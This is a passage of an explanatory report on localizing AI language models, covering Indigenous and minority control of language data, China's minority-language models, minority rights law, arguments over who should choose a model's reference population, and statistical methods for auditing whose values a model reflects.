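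- Ethics. Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern throughout.

Authority to control is the most demanding CARE principle for a model developer. A speaker may consent to a recording, but under this principle the speaker's people should also have a say in how a model uses their language. The CARE principles aren't law, so a group can enforce them only through a contract, a licence or some other legal right.

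### A voice kept out of public release

A text-to-speech model can make a person appear to say anything. Telkom University describes how a researcher named Keegan decided not to release such a model publicly. He instead began talks with the three iwi (tribes) of Katipa, whose voice the model uses, because he thinks they should be its guardians rather than the university. A company in Wellington donated a year of hosting and computing power for the model.

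Keeping the model private lets the iwi decide who may use the voice, while a public release would be hard to reverse. But other Māori learners and developers may have to do without the model if it stays private. The researcher in this case was willing to negotiate, but people whose posts are already in a company's training data usually have no chance to do so.

### Tibetan and Uyghur models in China

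Chinese officials present minority-language technology as a service to minorities. When a state bureau developed translation software for seven languages in 2019 and 2020, a senior official said it built bridges between ethnic cultures. In 2025, the border city of Khorgos got a government service platform that can process Uyghur and Kazakh. Such tools can be useful to people who struggle with Mandarin. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) notes growing demand for translation between Mandarin and minority languages to support political, economic and cultural exchange.

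Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) wrote *The party's AI* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with money from the Human Rights Foundation. The report documents how the Chinese state also supports minority-language models to monitor public opinion. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly because the markets are small, so the state pays for models in these languages. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing develops models in all four and plans a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to monitor posts, analyse sentiment and give early warnings.

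According to the laboratory's website, monitoring helps maintain stability and ethnic unity when people with bad motives spread false information. The site is good evidence of what the laboratory's researchers intend, but weaker evidence of how widely police or censors already use such systems. Ryan and colleagues say that the state is developing this kind of analysis and in some cases already testing it, and they acknowledge that China's secrecy makes their evidence incomplete.

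The laboratory may still collect information from speakers who leave China, because it also plans to gather online information from countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

State media say that DeepZang, a Tibetan chatbot for the public, is an authentic source on Tibetan culture, history and politics and will "prevent the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values". In *DeepZang*, the advocacy group International Campaign for Tibet calls the chatbot a vehicle for propaganda. The group also objects to the chatbot's name, which uses the Chinese word for Tibet, "Zang", instead of the Tibetan "Bod".

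China's national standard applies the state's content rules to every language a service supports. A Tibetan chatbot gives speakers a tool in their own language, but the standard also requires it to refuse some questions in Tibetan.

Tibetans and Uyghurs may want better translation but not want officials to use the same technology to read their messages. The campaign can publish its objections because it works from abroad, but residents who oppose the models have no safe way to say so.

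### What minority rights law could require

Three international texts bear on these demands. None imposes duties directly on a developer, but each could influence what a state makes developers do.

| Text | Legal force | What it could require of a state | How a group can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Binds states that have ratified it. China has signed but not ratified. | Let members of minorities enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language, and protect them from others who interfere | Complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, if the state allows it. New Zealand does, India does not. |
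| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples | Not a binding treaty | Seek Indigenous peoples' consent before adopting measures that affect them, and recognize their control over their cultural heritage | Rely on it in negotiations, policy and some national courts |
| Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities | Binds European states that have ratified it. France has not. | Support minority cultures and languages, avoid forced assimilation and enable minorities to take part in decisions | Submit evidence to the experts who monitor each state. Individuals cannot complain. |

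Article 27 would be most useful where a state uses a model to suppress a language or makes essential services depend on a model that doesn't work in that language. It probably wouldn't entitle every minority to a chatbot. Dalits may not count as an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority, so equality law is a better basis for their claims. The UN committee on racial discrimination treats caste discrimination as discrimination based on descent, but India rejects that reading.

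The Declaration supports groups like Te Hiku more directly. Its Article 31 covers control over cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and Article 19 covers consent to legislative and administrative measures. A group could argue that a government's purchase of a national model is such a measure. That argument would have little effect in China, which supported the Declaration but says it has no Indigenous peoples.

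In Estonia, where the school app works in Estonian by default, families of Russian-speaking pupils could use the European convention to argue that the state should let them take part in decisions about the app. The argument is weaker for those families who are not citizens, because Estonia limits its definition of national minorities to citizens.

UN bodies have begun to address AI more directly. De Varennes (2023), then the special rapporteur on minority issues, named AI as a new source of threats to minorities. Ashwini, in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, identifies data problems, algorithm design, deliberate discrimination and weak accountability as ways AI contributes to racism. The UN made AI the theme of its 2025 International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples.

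The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) explains how the UN's principles on business apply when organizations buy and use AI. Under these principles, companies should identify and address harm to human rights, but the principles aren't binding in themselves. The UN human rights chief's report of 18 June 2026 also makes such checks central to states' duties throughout an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*.

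The current UN rapporteur on minority issues has visited the EU and is due to report in March 2027, according to *Statement by UN Special Rapporteur highlights gaps in EU minority protection* from FUEN, a federation of European minorities. FUEN has also held a forum on AI and minority languages.

It is unclear whether anyone has brought a complaint about a language model under any of the three texts. Te Hiku's experience suggests that a domestic claim can be more useful, since a treaty claim over radio spectrum helped fund its research.

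### Who speaks for the group

When a minority gains control, the choice of reference population has to be made within the group. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data, argues that debates on Māori data sovereignty have relied on European ideas of Māori society and on licences that conflict with Māori sovereignty. He proposes five new licences that build on Te Hiku's original one and are based partly on the Treaty of Waitangi and New Zealand's 1835 declaration of independence. Te Hiku and Taiuru both want Māori control, but they disagree about its legal basis. Keegan's talks with three iwi (tribes) show another possible level of authority. A broadcaster, a tribe and Māori as a whole could each claim to be the right guardian.

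Caste categories can hide similar differences. In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with fixed groups miss how caste shapes everyday interactions, such as who eats or prays together. They generated 1,536 images with Gemini, many showing two people, and included Muslim and Christian names because caste exists in those communities too. They also cite a warning against making a community look uniform and hiding the inequalities within it. A panel of Dalit scholars could improve a developer's tests and still know little about the lives of Dalit sanitation workers.

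A group's own model can also fail its dissenters. In the country with groups A, B and C, 90 percent of C would take in a widowed parent and 10 percent would pay for a carer. Suppose a third of C are under 30, and 24 percent of them would pay for a carer, compared with 3 percent of older members. People under 30 then make up 80 percent of the dissenters. If a council of elders writes the advice, it may believe that everyone in C agrees.

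The UN Human Rights Committee has dealt with such conflicts outside AI. In 2000, it rejected a complaint from Māori who opposed a settlement of fishing claims that other Māori had negotiated. New Zealand had consulted Māori broadly and considered what fishing meant to them. In 1981, the committee had sided with Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman who lost her legal status as an Indian and her right to live on her reserve because she married a man without that status. These decisions suggest that a state may rely on an agreement that some members of a group oppose if it consults the group widely, but should not cut a person off from their culture without good reason.

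Under Article 3 of the European convention, people who belong to a national minority may also choose whether to be treated as members, and that choice must not disadvantage them. Applied to a chatbot, this would let a young woman from group C ask for advice based on her group's customs, ask for advice that ignores them, or decline to name her group.

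## Who should choose: the arguments for states, developers, residents and groups

A woman who decides whether a chatbot should follow her group's customs is choosing her own reference population. There are also arguments, each different, for letting governments, developers or panels of residents make that choice.

| Who would choose | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A localized model has to obey the country's law, and the state answers for that law. An elected government also speaks for its people. | The government should choose. |
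| The developer | Some limits should hold in every country. Only the developer controls the model in all of them. | The developer should choose. |
| Residents | People who live with a model's answers should have a say in them. A representative panel can express their views at a reasonable cost. | A panel of residents should choose. |
| Groups or individual users | People in one country differ over family, faith and duty. A model can follow different settings for different users. | Users, or the groups they belong to, should choose for themselves. |

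Whoever chooses the reference population doesn't have to choose their own group. Citizens could vote for a public health chatbot that reflects all residents, and a ministry could leave the choice to its statistics office.

### The state

Voters in Estonia can remove a minister who signs a bad contract for a school chatbot, but not anyone at OpenAI. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues on similar grounds that a state's territory should determine who makes democratic decisions together. In her view, states secure the equal rights that democracy needs, their people have enough solidarity to accept compromises, and each representative has a clear set of constituents.

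But a government does not necessarily speak for its population, especially where nobody can vote it out, as in the United Arab Emirates. Even an elected government may have no mandate on questions such as what a daughter owes her parents, because people may have voted for it for other reasons, such as its tax policy.

Defenders of state choice can reply that an unelected government is still responsible for the country's law, and that a foreign company has even less of a mandate. This is a good reply on legal questions, since someone has to tell the developer what the country prohibits, but it is much weaker on everyday advice, which the law mostly doesn't cover. An unelected government could find out what residents think about such advice, but its claim to choose would then depend on their views, not on its own authority.

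Elected governments have a better claim, but democracy also limits that claim. Song counts freedom of religion and of non-political speech among the conditions of political equality. A majority that used a national chatbot to disparage a minority's faith would therefore damage the equality that gives its votes their authority.

### The developer

If each client set its own limits on the model, a government could write a contract that allowed the model to help persecute a minority. A developer can refuse such requests everywhere, as OpenAI promises to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a single published set of rules gives outsiders a reference point they can criticize.

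However, a developer's staff answer to its managers and owners, and nobody in the country can dismiss them. The paying client may also be the government whose critics need protection. A company may lose the contract if it refuses a government's request, but may lose nothing if it quietly gives in. The company can reply that its published rules bind it, and that journalists, rivals and foreign regulators would punish a breach. But they must first notice the breach, which is harder when the client is a government running the model inside its own offices.

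The argument also supports only part of its conclusion. Limits that apply in every country have to be set by one party, but that party doesn't also have to set local norms. For example, a developer can forbid help with persecution everywhere without deciding whether Estonian daughters should care for their parents.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that a few people now make most of the important design choices, and that others could take part at every stage, starting with deciding whether to build a system. This concentration explains why developers often end up choosing the reference population, but it doesn't give them a right to choose it.

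### Panels of residents

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision, offers several ways to involve residents. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from the idea of consulting everyone a system will affect. If a developer can't ask all of them, it could draw a representative sample, let them elect representatives, or let each person delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children would need someone to speak for them. Until then, developers had recruited raters mainly through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which reach people looking for paid work online.

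In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, had a sample of the American public write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not allow it, and they screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.
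2. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation left 275 statements.
3. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
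4. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, for example for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and maths. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The participants had asked for impartiality, and the researchers think the model's answers were less representative because it more often declined to give an opinion.

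The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024, the company said it had added a disability rights principle from the research to Claude 3's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with a statement reduces this problem, because a statement that one group rejects scores low however popular it is with the other. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.72, which would have fallen just below the cut-off of 0.723.

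The same rule keeps contested questions out of the constitution. Suppose the software finds three opinion groups that match A, B and C, and the question is what to do about a widowed parent who can no longer live alone. "Pay for a carer" would score 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.02, and "take the parent in" would score 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.13. Neither would get in, so the model's advice would depend on its earlier training. If C's members voted like everyone else on most other statements, the software might not recognize them as a group, and they would lose their power to block statements.

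### OpenAI's survey and Taiwan's assembly

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

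A researcher and a model each drafted changes to the Spec from these disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and the company did not check the final proposals with the participants. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included the guidelines on generating political content. The revised rules influence models only through later training and instructions.

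The survey is a poor basis for localizing a model. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other countries averaged about 37 participants each. A percentage based on 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 points. All participants also had to read English. They could write their own criteria for a good answer. However, OpenAI explains in a later analysis that only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so nobody knows how many others shared it.

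OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Both companies looked for agreement, but the choice of reference population matters most where people disagree.

Taiwan's government held a national assembly on AI in March 2024. It had joined the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of public consultations in May 2023, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies*. To recruit participants, officials texted 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, a rate of under 1%. The organizers then selected respondents to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. Meeting online in 44 groups, 447 citizens discussed how large platforms should use AI against false information, according to the ministry's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

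Participants disagreed over whether to rely on company self-regulation or stricter government oversight. They wanted AI systems to cite varied sources, mainly peer-reviewed research and mainstream news. In April, the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies, which were open to submitting their models to a government evaluation centre. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would require online advertisements to disclose deepfakes. It reported no change to any model.

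The assembly did not discuss whose norms a chatbot should follow. Matching its members to the population by gender, age and residence also did not guarantee places for ethnic minorities. Indigenous people make up about 2.6 percent of Taiwan's population, so their proportional share of the 447 seats would be about 12.

In all three cases, the sponsor decided whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers. This control is the most serious objection to panels, because a government or company can use a panel to lend authority to a choice it has already made. The best reply is that a sponsor can commit in advance, for instance by publishing the sampling rules and promising to adopt or publicly answer each recommendation. That promise would make the panel harder to ignore, but the sponsor would still have chosen whom to invite.

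### Settings for groups and individuals

A developer could avoid much of this by letting people choose their own settings. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reaffirmed a commitment to let people customize the company's models within safety limits. *Defining the demos* offers a principle that also supports letting groups choose: any collection of people may run their common affairs as they like, provided they don't harm outsiders. Māori control of Māori speech data fits this principle well.

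Rules that protect outsiders do not always protect members of the group. If a father sets the family's chatbot to tell everyone that daughters should stay at home, he harms no outsider, but his daughter may want different advice. Individual settings would protect her better than family or group settings, if she has her own account.

Most people, however, are likely to keep the settings they are given. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful". Suppose the default advice is to pay for a carer, which only 10 percent of group C prefer. If a fifth of C's members change the setting so that the model advises taking the parent in, still only 30 percent of the group get the answer they prefer.

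A developer could respond by offering several defaults and asking each new user to choose one. OpenAI mentions multiple defaults as a possible direction. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer could also collect feedback first and then group people who gave similar answers, whatever their nationality, instead of building a system for each country from its citizens' feedback. Grouping by answers would put a secular Dalit and a secular Brahmin together if they wanted the same advice, and neither would have to state their caste. But someone would still have to decide how many groups to form, and a small minority might not get its own.

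Personal settings don't work where a service must give everyone the same answer. A benefits office can't apply different eligibility rules because two claimants chose different settings. Conitzer and colleagues note that a federal government may want one system for all its citizens, and that running two would be like splitting the country. The office could still use one set of rules for eligibility and let claimants choose how its chatbot talks about family care. Personal settings are therefore suitable for some parts of a service, but this leaves open who should choose the common answer and the default.

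### A vote cannot settle who may vote

Bachmann and colleagues propose that different groups might get different weight at each stage of development, and that a democratic process, such as a council advised by experts, should set the weights. But somebody would first have to decide who may sit on the council or elect it.

In 1983, the political theorist Frederick Whelan described what he called the boundary problem. A group cannot vote on who its members should be without first deciding who may take part in that vote, and that decision requires an earlier one, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that the question of membership "cannot be decided democratically".

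Suppose the invented country with ten million adults votes on whether the national chatbot should reflect citizens only or all residents. Fifty-five percent of the eight million citizens prefer citizens only, and 90 percent of the two million foreign workers prefer all residents. "Citizens only" wins with 55 percent if only citizens vote, but "all residents" wins with 54 percent if the foreign workers vote too. Each electorate chooses the population that matches itself, so the results can't show which electorate should have voted.

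Social choice theory mostly assumes that the population has already been chosen. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys methods for combining conflicting judgments, which need a list of people whose judgments count. Under a standard requirement called anonymity, the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. This guarantees equal treatment only to people on the list.

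One response, from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is to let each society define its own people. Song cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who replied that the American South was undemocratic towards Black people when it excluded them from voting. If Dahl is right, democracy involves values as well as procedures, and those values can help determine who belongs on the list.

### All affected or all subjected

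In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin examined the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. As Song explains, he saw that this idea becomes circular if "affected" means actually affected by the decision, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in the group.

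For example, if a panel in Lagos leaves Hausa out of Nigeria's national model, Hausa speakers in Niger won't be able to use the model in their language. If the panel includes Hausa, they may use the model and have an interest in its advice. Until the panel decides, nobody can tell whether they should have had a seat on it. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world.

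Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in decisions that bind them, and especially in how a state uses force against them. The principle fits cases where an official relies on a model to check permits, because the official is exercising the state's power over applicants. But when a chatbot gives ordinary advice, such as telling a man to consult his parents, the advice doesn't bind him, so the principle may give nobody a claim to a say unless the state requires people to use the chatbot.

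*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that neither principle works as a general rule. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone else's choice of spouse but should have no vote on it, and pupils are subject to a teacher's authority but have no right to set the exam. It suggests that people's interests often bear more on how a decision should be made than on who should make it. So a ministry might be entitled to choose the reference population for its own chatbot, but only if it considers everyone who will depend on the answers.

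### Non-citizens, emigrants and speakers across a border

The principles lead to different reference populations if a developer fits the model to everyone who would have a say under each one. Suppose the invented country also has one million adult citizens abroad, of whom 20 percent think a grown child needs their parents' consent to take a job in another city. Another three million adults in a neighbouring country speak the minority language, and 90 percent of them hold that view. Both groups use the chatbot.

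| Basis for having a say | Who counts | Adults | Would answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Citizens at home and abroad | 9 million | 47% |
| All subjected to the country's law | All residents | 10 million | 54% |
| All affected by the chatbot | Residents, citizens abroad and speakers across the border | 14 million | 59% |

Some theorists would give people influence in proportion to their stake in a decision. If each citizen abroad and each speaker across the border counted half as much as a resident, the result would be 57 percent. A developer would need a defensible way to measure stakes, and Song notes that outsiders sometimes have more at stake than citizens.

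Resident non-citizens have a strong claim under both principles because they live under the country's law and use its services. *Who Should Decide?*, written by an Italian who lived in Britain, adds reasons that neither principle captures. It argues that excluding EU residents from the 2016 Brexit referendum seemed unfair partly because Britain could easily have included them and partly because they had moved there on terms that the vote might change. A foreign worker could make a similar complaint if a government replaced benefits staff who spoke the worker's language with a chatbot that did not.

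Emigrants have a weaker claim under the all-subjected principle, since most of their home country's laws no longer apply to them in practice. But many still depend on that country's consulates or have parents there who ask its chatbot for advice. *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) summarizes Ashwini Vasanthakumar's "stakeholder principle" as supporting some political influence for exiles, who often still have a stake in how their home country fares.

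Tibetan and Uyghur exiles have a stake in China's minority-language models. But they may remember customs as they were decades ago, or have adopted those of their new country. They are better placed to object to what a model suppresses than to say what a family in Lhasa now thinks about marriage.

Speakers across a border are the hardest case. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because they were almost certain to deal with one another often, on many matters and in important ways. Living close together was only a sign of these ties, and people now have them over long distances. A Hausa-speaking trader in northern Nigeria may have more such ties with customers in Niger than with anyone in Lagos.

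Nigeria's government can't hold a referendum in Niger, but people there could have a say without voting. Song discusses the philosopher David Miller's proposal that people whom a foreign state may coerce could send representatives to speak to its legislature before it decides. A developer could similarly ask Hausa speakers in Niger to review the model's answers and publish their objections, while leaving the final choice to Nigerians. Reviewers in Niger might accept the model's advice on trade but reject its advice on marriage, which the developer could then label as Nigerian.

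## Auditing whose values a localized model reflects

A developer who labels a chatbot's advice "Nigerian" is making a claim about Nigerians, which an auditor can check by asking them and the chatbot the same questions.

### An audit in six steps

1. State the claimed reference population. The auditor writes down who counts, such as "everyone aged 18 or over who lives in the country in 2026, whatever their citizenship". If the developer has named no population, the auditor can test several and report which one the model fits best.
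2. Pick the questions. They should resemble what people ask a chatbot, and some should be ones on which groups in the country disagree. The auditor fixes the list before seeing any of the model's answers, because it is tempting to drop questions that give awkward results.
3. Gather human answers by group. An existing survey will do if it recorded people's group and reached enough members of each.
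4. Query the model in every language the groups speak, in several wordings, many times, with and without personas. Answers without a persona show what an ordinary user gets, while answers with one show whether the model can speak for a group when told to. Refusals count as results.
5. Measure the distance between the model's answers and each group's.
6. Report the distance for each group, with the number of people behind it and the margin of error.

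In the fourth step, the auditor can ask the model the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or ask it once to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. The two methods measure different things. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, cite earlier research in which models could often describe a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce them when answering one question at a time. An auditor who wants to know what advice users get should therefore count answers.

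### Matching answers and moving opinion

Suppose an auditor asks a group whether they agree that a grown child needs their parents' consent to take a job in another city. Fifty percent strongly agree, 20 percent agree, 20 percent disagree and 10 percent strongly disagree.

The simplest measure is the share of matching answers, or the chance that the model and a random member of the group give the same answer. A model that always says "agree" matches 20 percent of the group, and so does one that always says "disagree", although "disagree" is further from what most members think.

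Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each move as the share of answers moved times the number of steps. To turn the group's answers into "agree" for everyone, 50 percent move one step from "strongly agree", 20 percent move one step from "disagree" and 10 percent move two steps from "strongly disagree". The total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9. The longest possible move on this scale is three steps, so the auditor divides by 3 and gets 0.30, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they are entirely at opposite ends of the scale.

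| Model's answers | Matching answers | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always "strongly agree" | 50% | 0.30 |
| Always "agree" | 20% | 0.30 |
| Always "disagree" | 20% | 0.43 |
| The same spread as the group's | 34% | 0 |

The share of matching answers, like KorNAT's scoring, favours a model that gives the most common answer, while Wasserstein distance favours one that reproduces the population's disagreement. Wasserstein distance works only when the options have an order. For a question such as which relative should look after a widowed parent, the auditor has to use matching answers or compare the percentages option by option.

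### When the shape of opinion flatters a model

Czolgowski and Iyasele used this distance to test whether models fit the country they come from. They asked Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 one World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 personas, defined by country, sex, age group and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was not in the latest round of the survey.

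| Model | Distance from Chinese personas | From Slovak personas | From American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model fitted its own country best, and the Chinese model fitted China worst of all. Bielik and Gemma both came closest to the Chinese respondents, which the researchers attribute to the shape of the distributions rather than to cultural understanding. In China, 52 percent of respondents chose 1, so a model whose answers cluster near the bottom of the scale gets close to most of them. American answers are far more spread out, with 39 percent at 10 and another cluster at 1.

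A rough calculation supports this explanation. The average Chinese answer is 2.8, so a program that always printed "1" would be about (2.8 − 1) ÷ 9 = 0.20 away from Chinese opinion. Bielik did only slightly better, and Gemma no better. If a population were split evenly between 1 and 10, a model that gave only one answer could never get closer than 0.50. Auditors could allow for this by printing the score of the best single answer beside each model's score, so that readers can see how much the model improves on it.

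Gemma's result for China may be unreliable. According to the paper, Gemma answers 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. A model that did so would be at least (7 − 2.8) ÷ 9 = 0.47 from an average of 2.8, more than twice the distance in the table, so either the description or the figure is wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on answers from the five groups it fitted worst, all of them American. They trained it on other survey questions and tested it again on the one about God. The distance for the five groups fell by 16.8 percent on average, and the average for the other 58 showed no statistically significant change. But that second average combined a 10 percent improvement for Slovak personas with a 50 percent deterioration for Chinese ones, so an auditor who reported only the average would have missed the harm. After training, the five worst-fitted groups were all older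 Chinese people.

The same could happen between groups within a country, but the study can't show this because its personas don't specify ethnicity, religion or language. The study also excludes groups with fewer than ten respondents, which removes nine of 72 combinations, seven of them American.

### What a country score reports and hides

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models' answers to 144 questions with those of survey respondents in 66 countries and territories. They scored each model's fit with a country as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions, so 1 is a perfect fit. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. A gap of 0.11 is like moving everyone's answer by a third of a step on a four-option question.

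A model can score high on a country simply because that country is close to the world average. The researchers therefore also scored how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. For Chile, that average scored higher than DeepSeek-R1.

For ten countries, the researchers also changed the language of the prompt and told the models to answer as someone from that country. The table shows average scores across the eight models.

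| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| In the national language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| In English, with a national persona | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| In the national language, with a national persona | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Changing the language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped most. An auditor who tested only in English would therefore understate how well a model fits these countries. In Spanish, the models may instead have moved towards an average of all Spanish-speaking countries.

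Because these scores come from models that estimated percentages, they measure a model's knowledge of opinion more than the advice it would give. In the prompt without a persona, the models estimated how "humans" may respond, so a high American score there means that their estimates for people in general resemble Americans' answers.

The gaps in the scores start with who can take the survey. Its organizers translate the questionnaire into every language spoken natively by at least 15 percent of a country's people. In Vietnam it was available only in Vietnamese, and in China only in Chinese. An Ede speaker who doesn't know Vietnamese could not take part, so Vietnam's score doesn't measure how well a model reflects the values of people like her.

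The language test also left out countries where people could answer in more than one language, such as Nigeria, India and Singapore. Liu and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, since their published national results may mix speakers of several languages. But these are the countries where the choice of language most affects whose opinions a model reflects.

Even if a survey reached everyone, its average would hide how poorly a model matches the opinions of a small group. Suppose a model is 0.10 away from the opinions of 98 percent of the population and 0.50 away from those of the other 2 percent. The average distance is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.108. The 2 percent lower the country's score from 0.900 to 0.892, a difference nobody would notice.

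### How many people a small group needs

Reporting by group is hard because national surveys are small. A survey of 1,000 people contains about 20 members of a 2 percent minority. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of people. It is widest when opinion is evenly split, and for 20 people it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 20), or about 22 points. If 50 percent of them give an answer, the true share in the minority could be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent.

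| Members interviewed | Margin of error | Size of a general survey that would include them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 points | 5,000 |
| 385 | 5 points | About 19,000 |

Few survey teams can afford 19,000 interviews. They can instead oversample the group, deliberately interviewing more members than its share of the population would give. With 385 members and 980 other people, the survey needs 1,365 interviews. In the national figures, each member's answer counts about a nineteenth as much as a non-member's, so the group doesn't distort the average. Splitting the 385 members by sex widens the margin of error to 7 points for each half, so auditors looking for disagreement between men and women in the group need to interview more members.

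Oversampling also requires a way to find the group's members. In a country whose census doesn't record ethnicity, the survey team may have no list to draw from. The team could sample districts where many members live, but would miss those who have moved to the capital, whose views may differ.

Small samples can also make a model seem to misrepresent a group when it doesn't, and averaging over many questions doesn't fix this. Suppose a minority is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and the model reproduces that split exactly. In a sample of 20 people, chance alone will put the result about 9 points away from 50 percent on average. These errors fall on both sides of 50 percent, but they don't cancel out because a distance can't be negative. With 385 people, the false gap shrinks to about 2 points. An auditor should subtract the gap expected by chance before concluding that a model fits a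 small group worse than a large one.

Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the groups to correct by the lowest plausible value of each distance, so that noise would not produce false alarms. This is sensible when training is the next step. But the range of plausible values was about 0.30 wide for groups of about ten people, compared with less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300, so this method can miss a small group that is badly served.

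### Comparing answers across languages

An auditor without a survey can ask a model the same questions in two languages and compare the answers. This is much cheaper than running a survey, but it shows only whether the answers change with the language, not whose opinions they match.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and healthcare. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the passages for and against. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in that position, while all effects involving the choice of model accounted for 12 percent. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't correct the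 lean with one adjustment per language, and an auditor has to report results by both language and topic.

However, the systematic part was only 12 percent of the variation. The other 88 percent came from differences among the ten prompts for the same model, language and topic, and it persisted when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output. Someone who asks each question only once is therefore mostly measuring the effect of its wording. Some of the language effect may also come from translation, because the researchers used only one set of translated phrases. Rewording a phrase, such as replacing "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.284.

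Researchers disagree about how much the language of a questionnaire affects a model's answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models' answers to the Political Compass questionnaire shifted between English, Spanish and French, and that the shifts were large enough to affect comparisons between models. It also cites a 2026 study that found very few significant differences between languages.

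One cause of such shifts, state media control, bears directly on localization. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine raters, who weren't told which answer was which, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. The researchers then tested commercial models in the languages of 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did.

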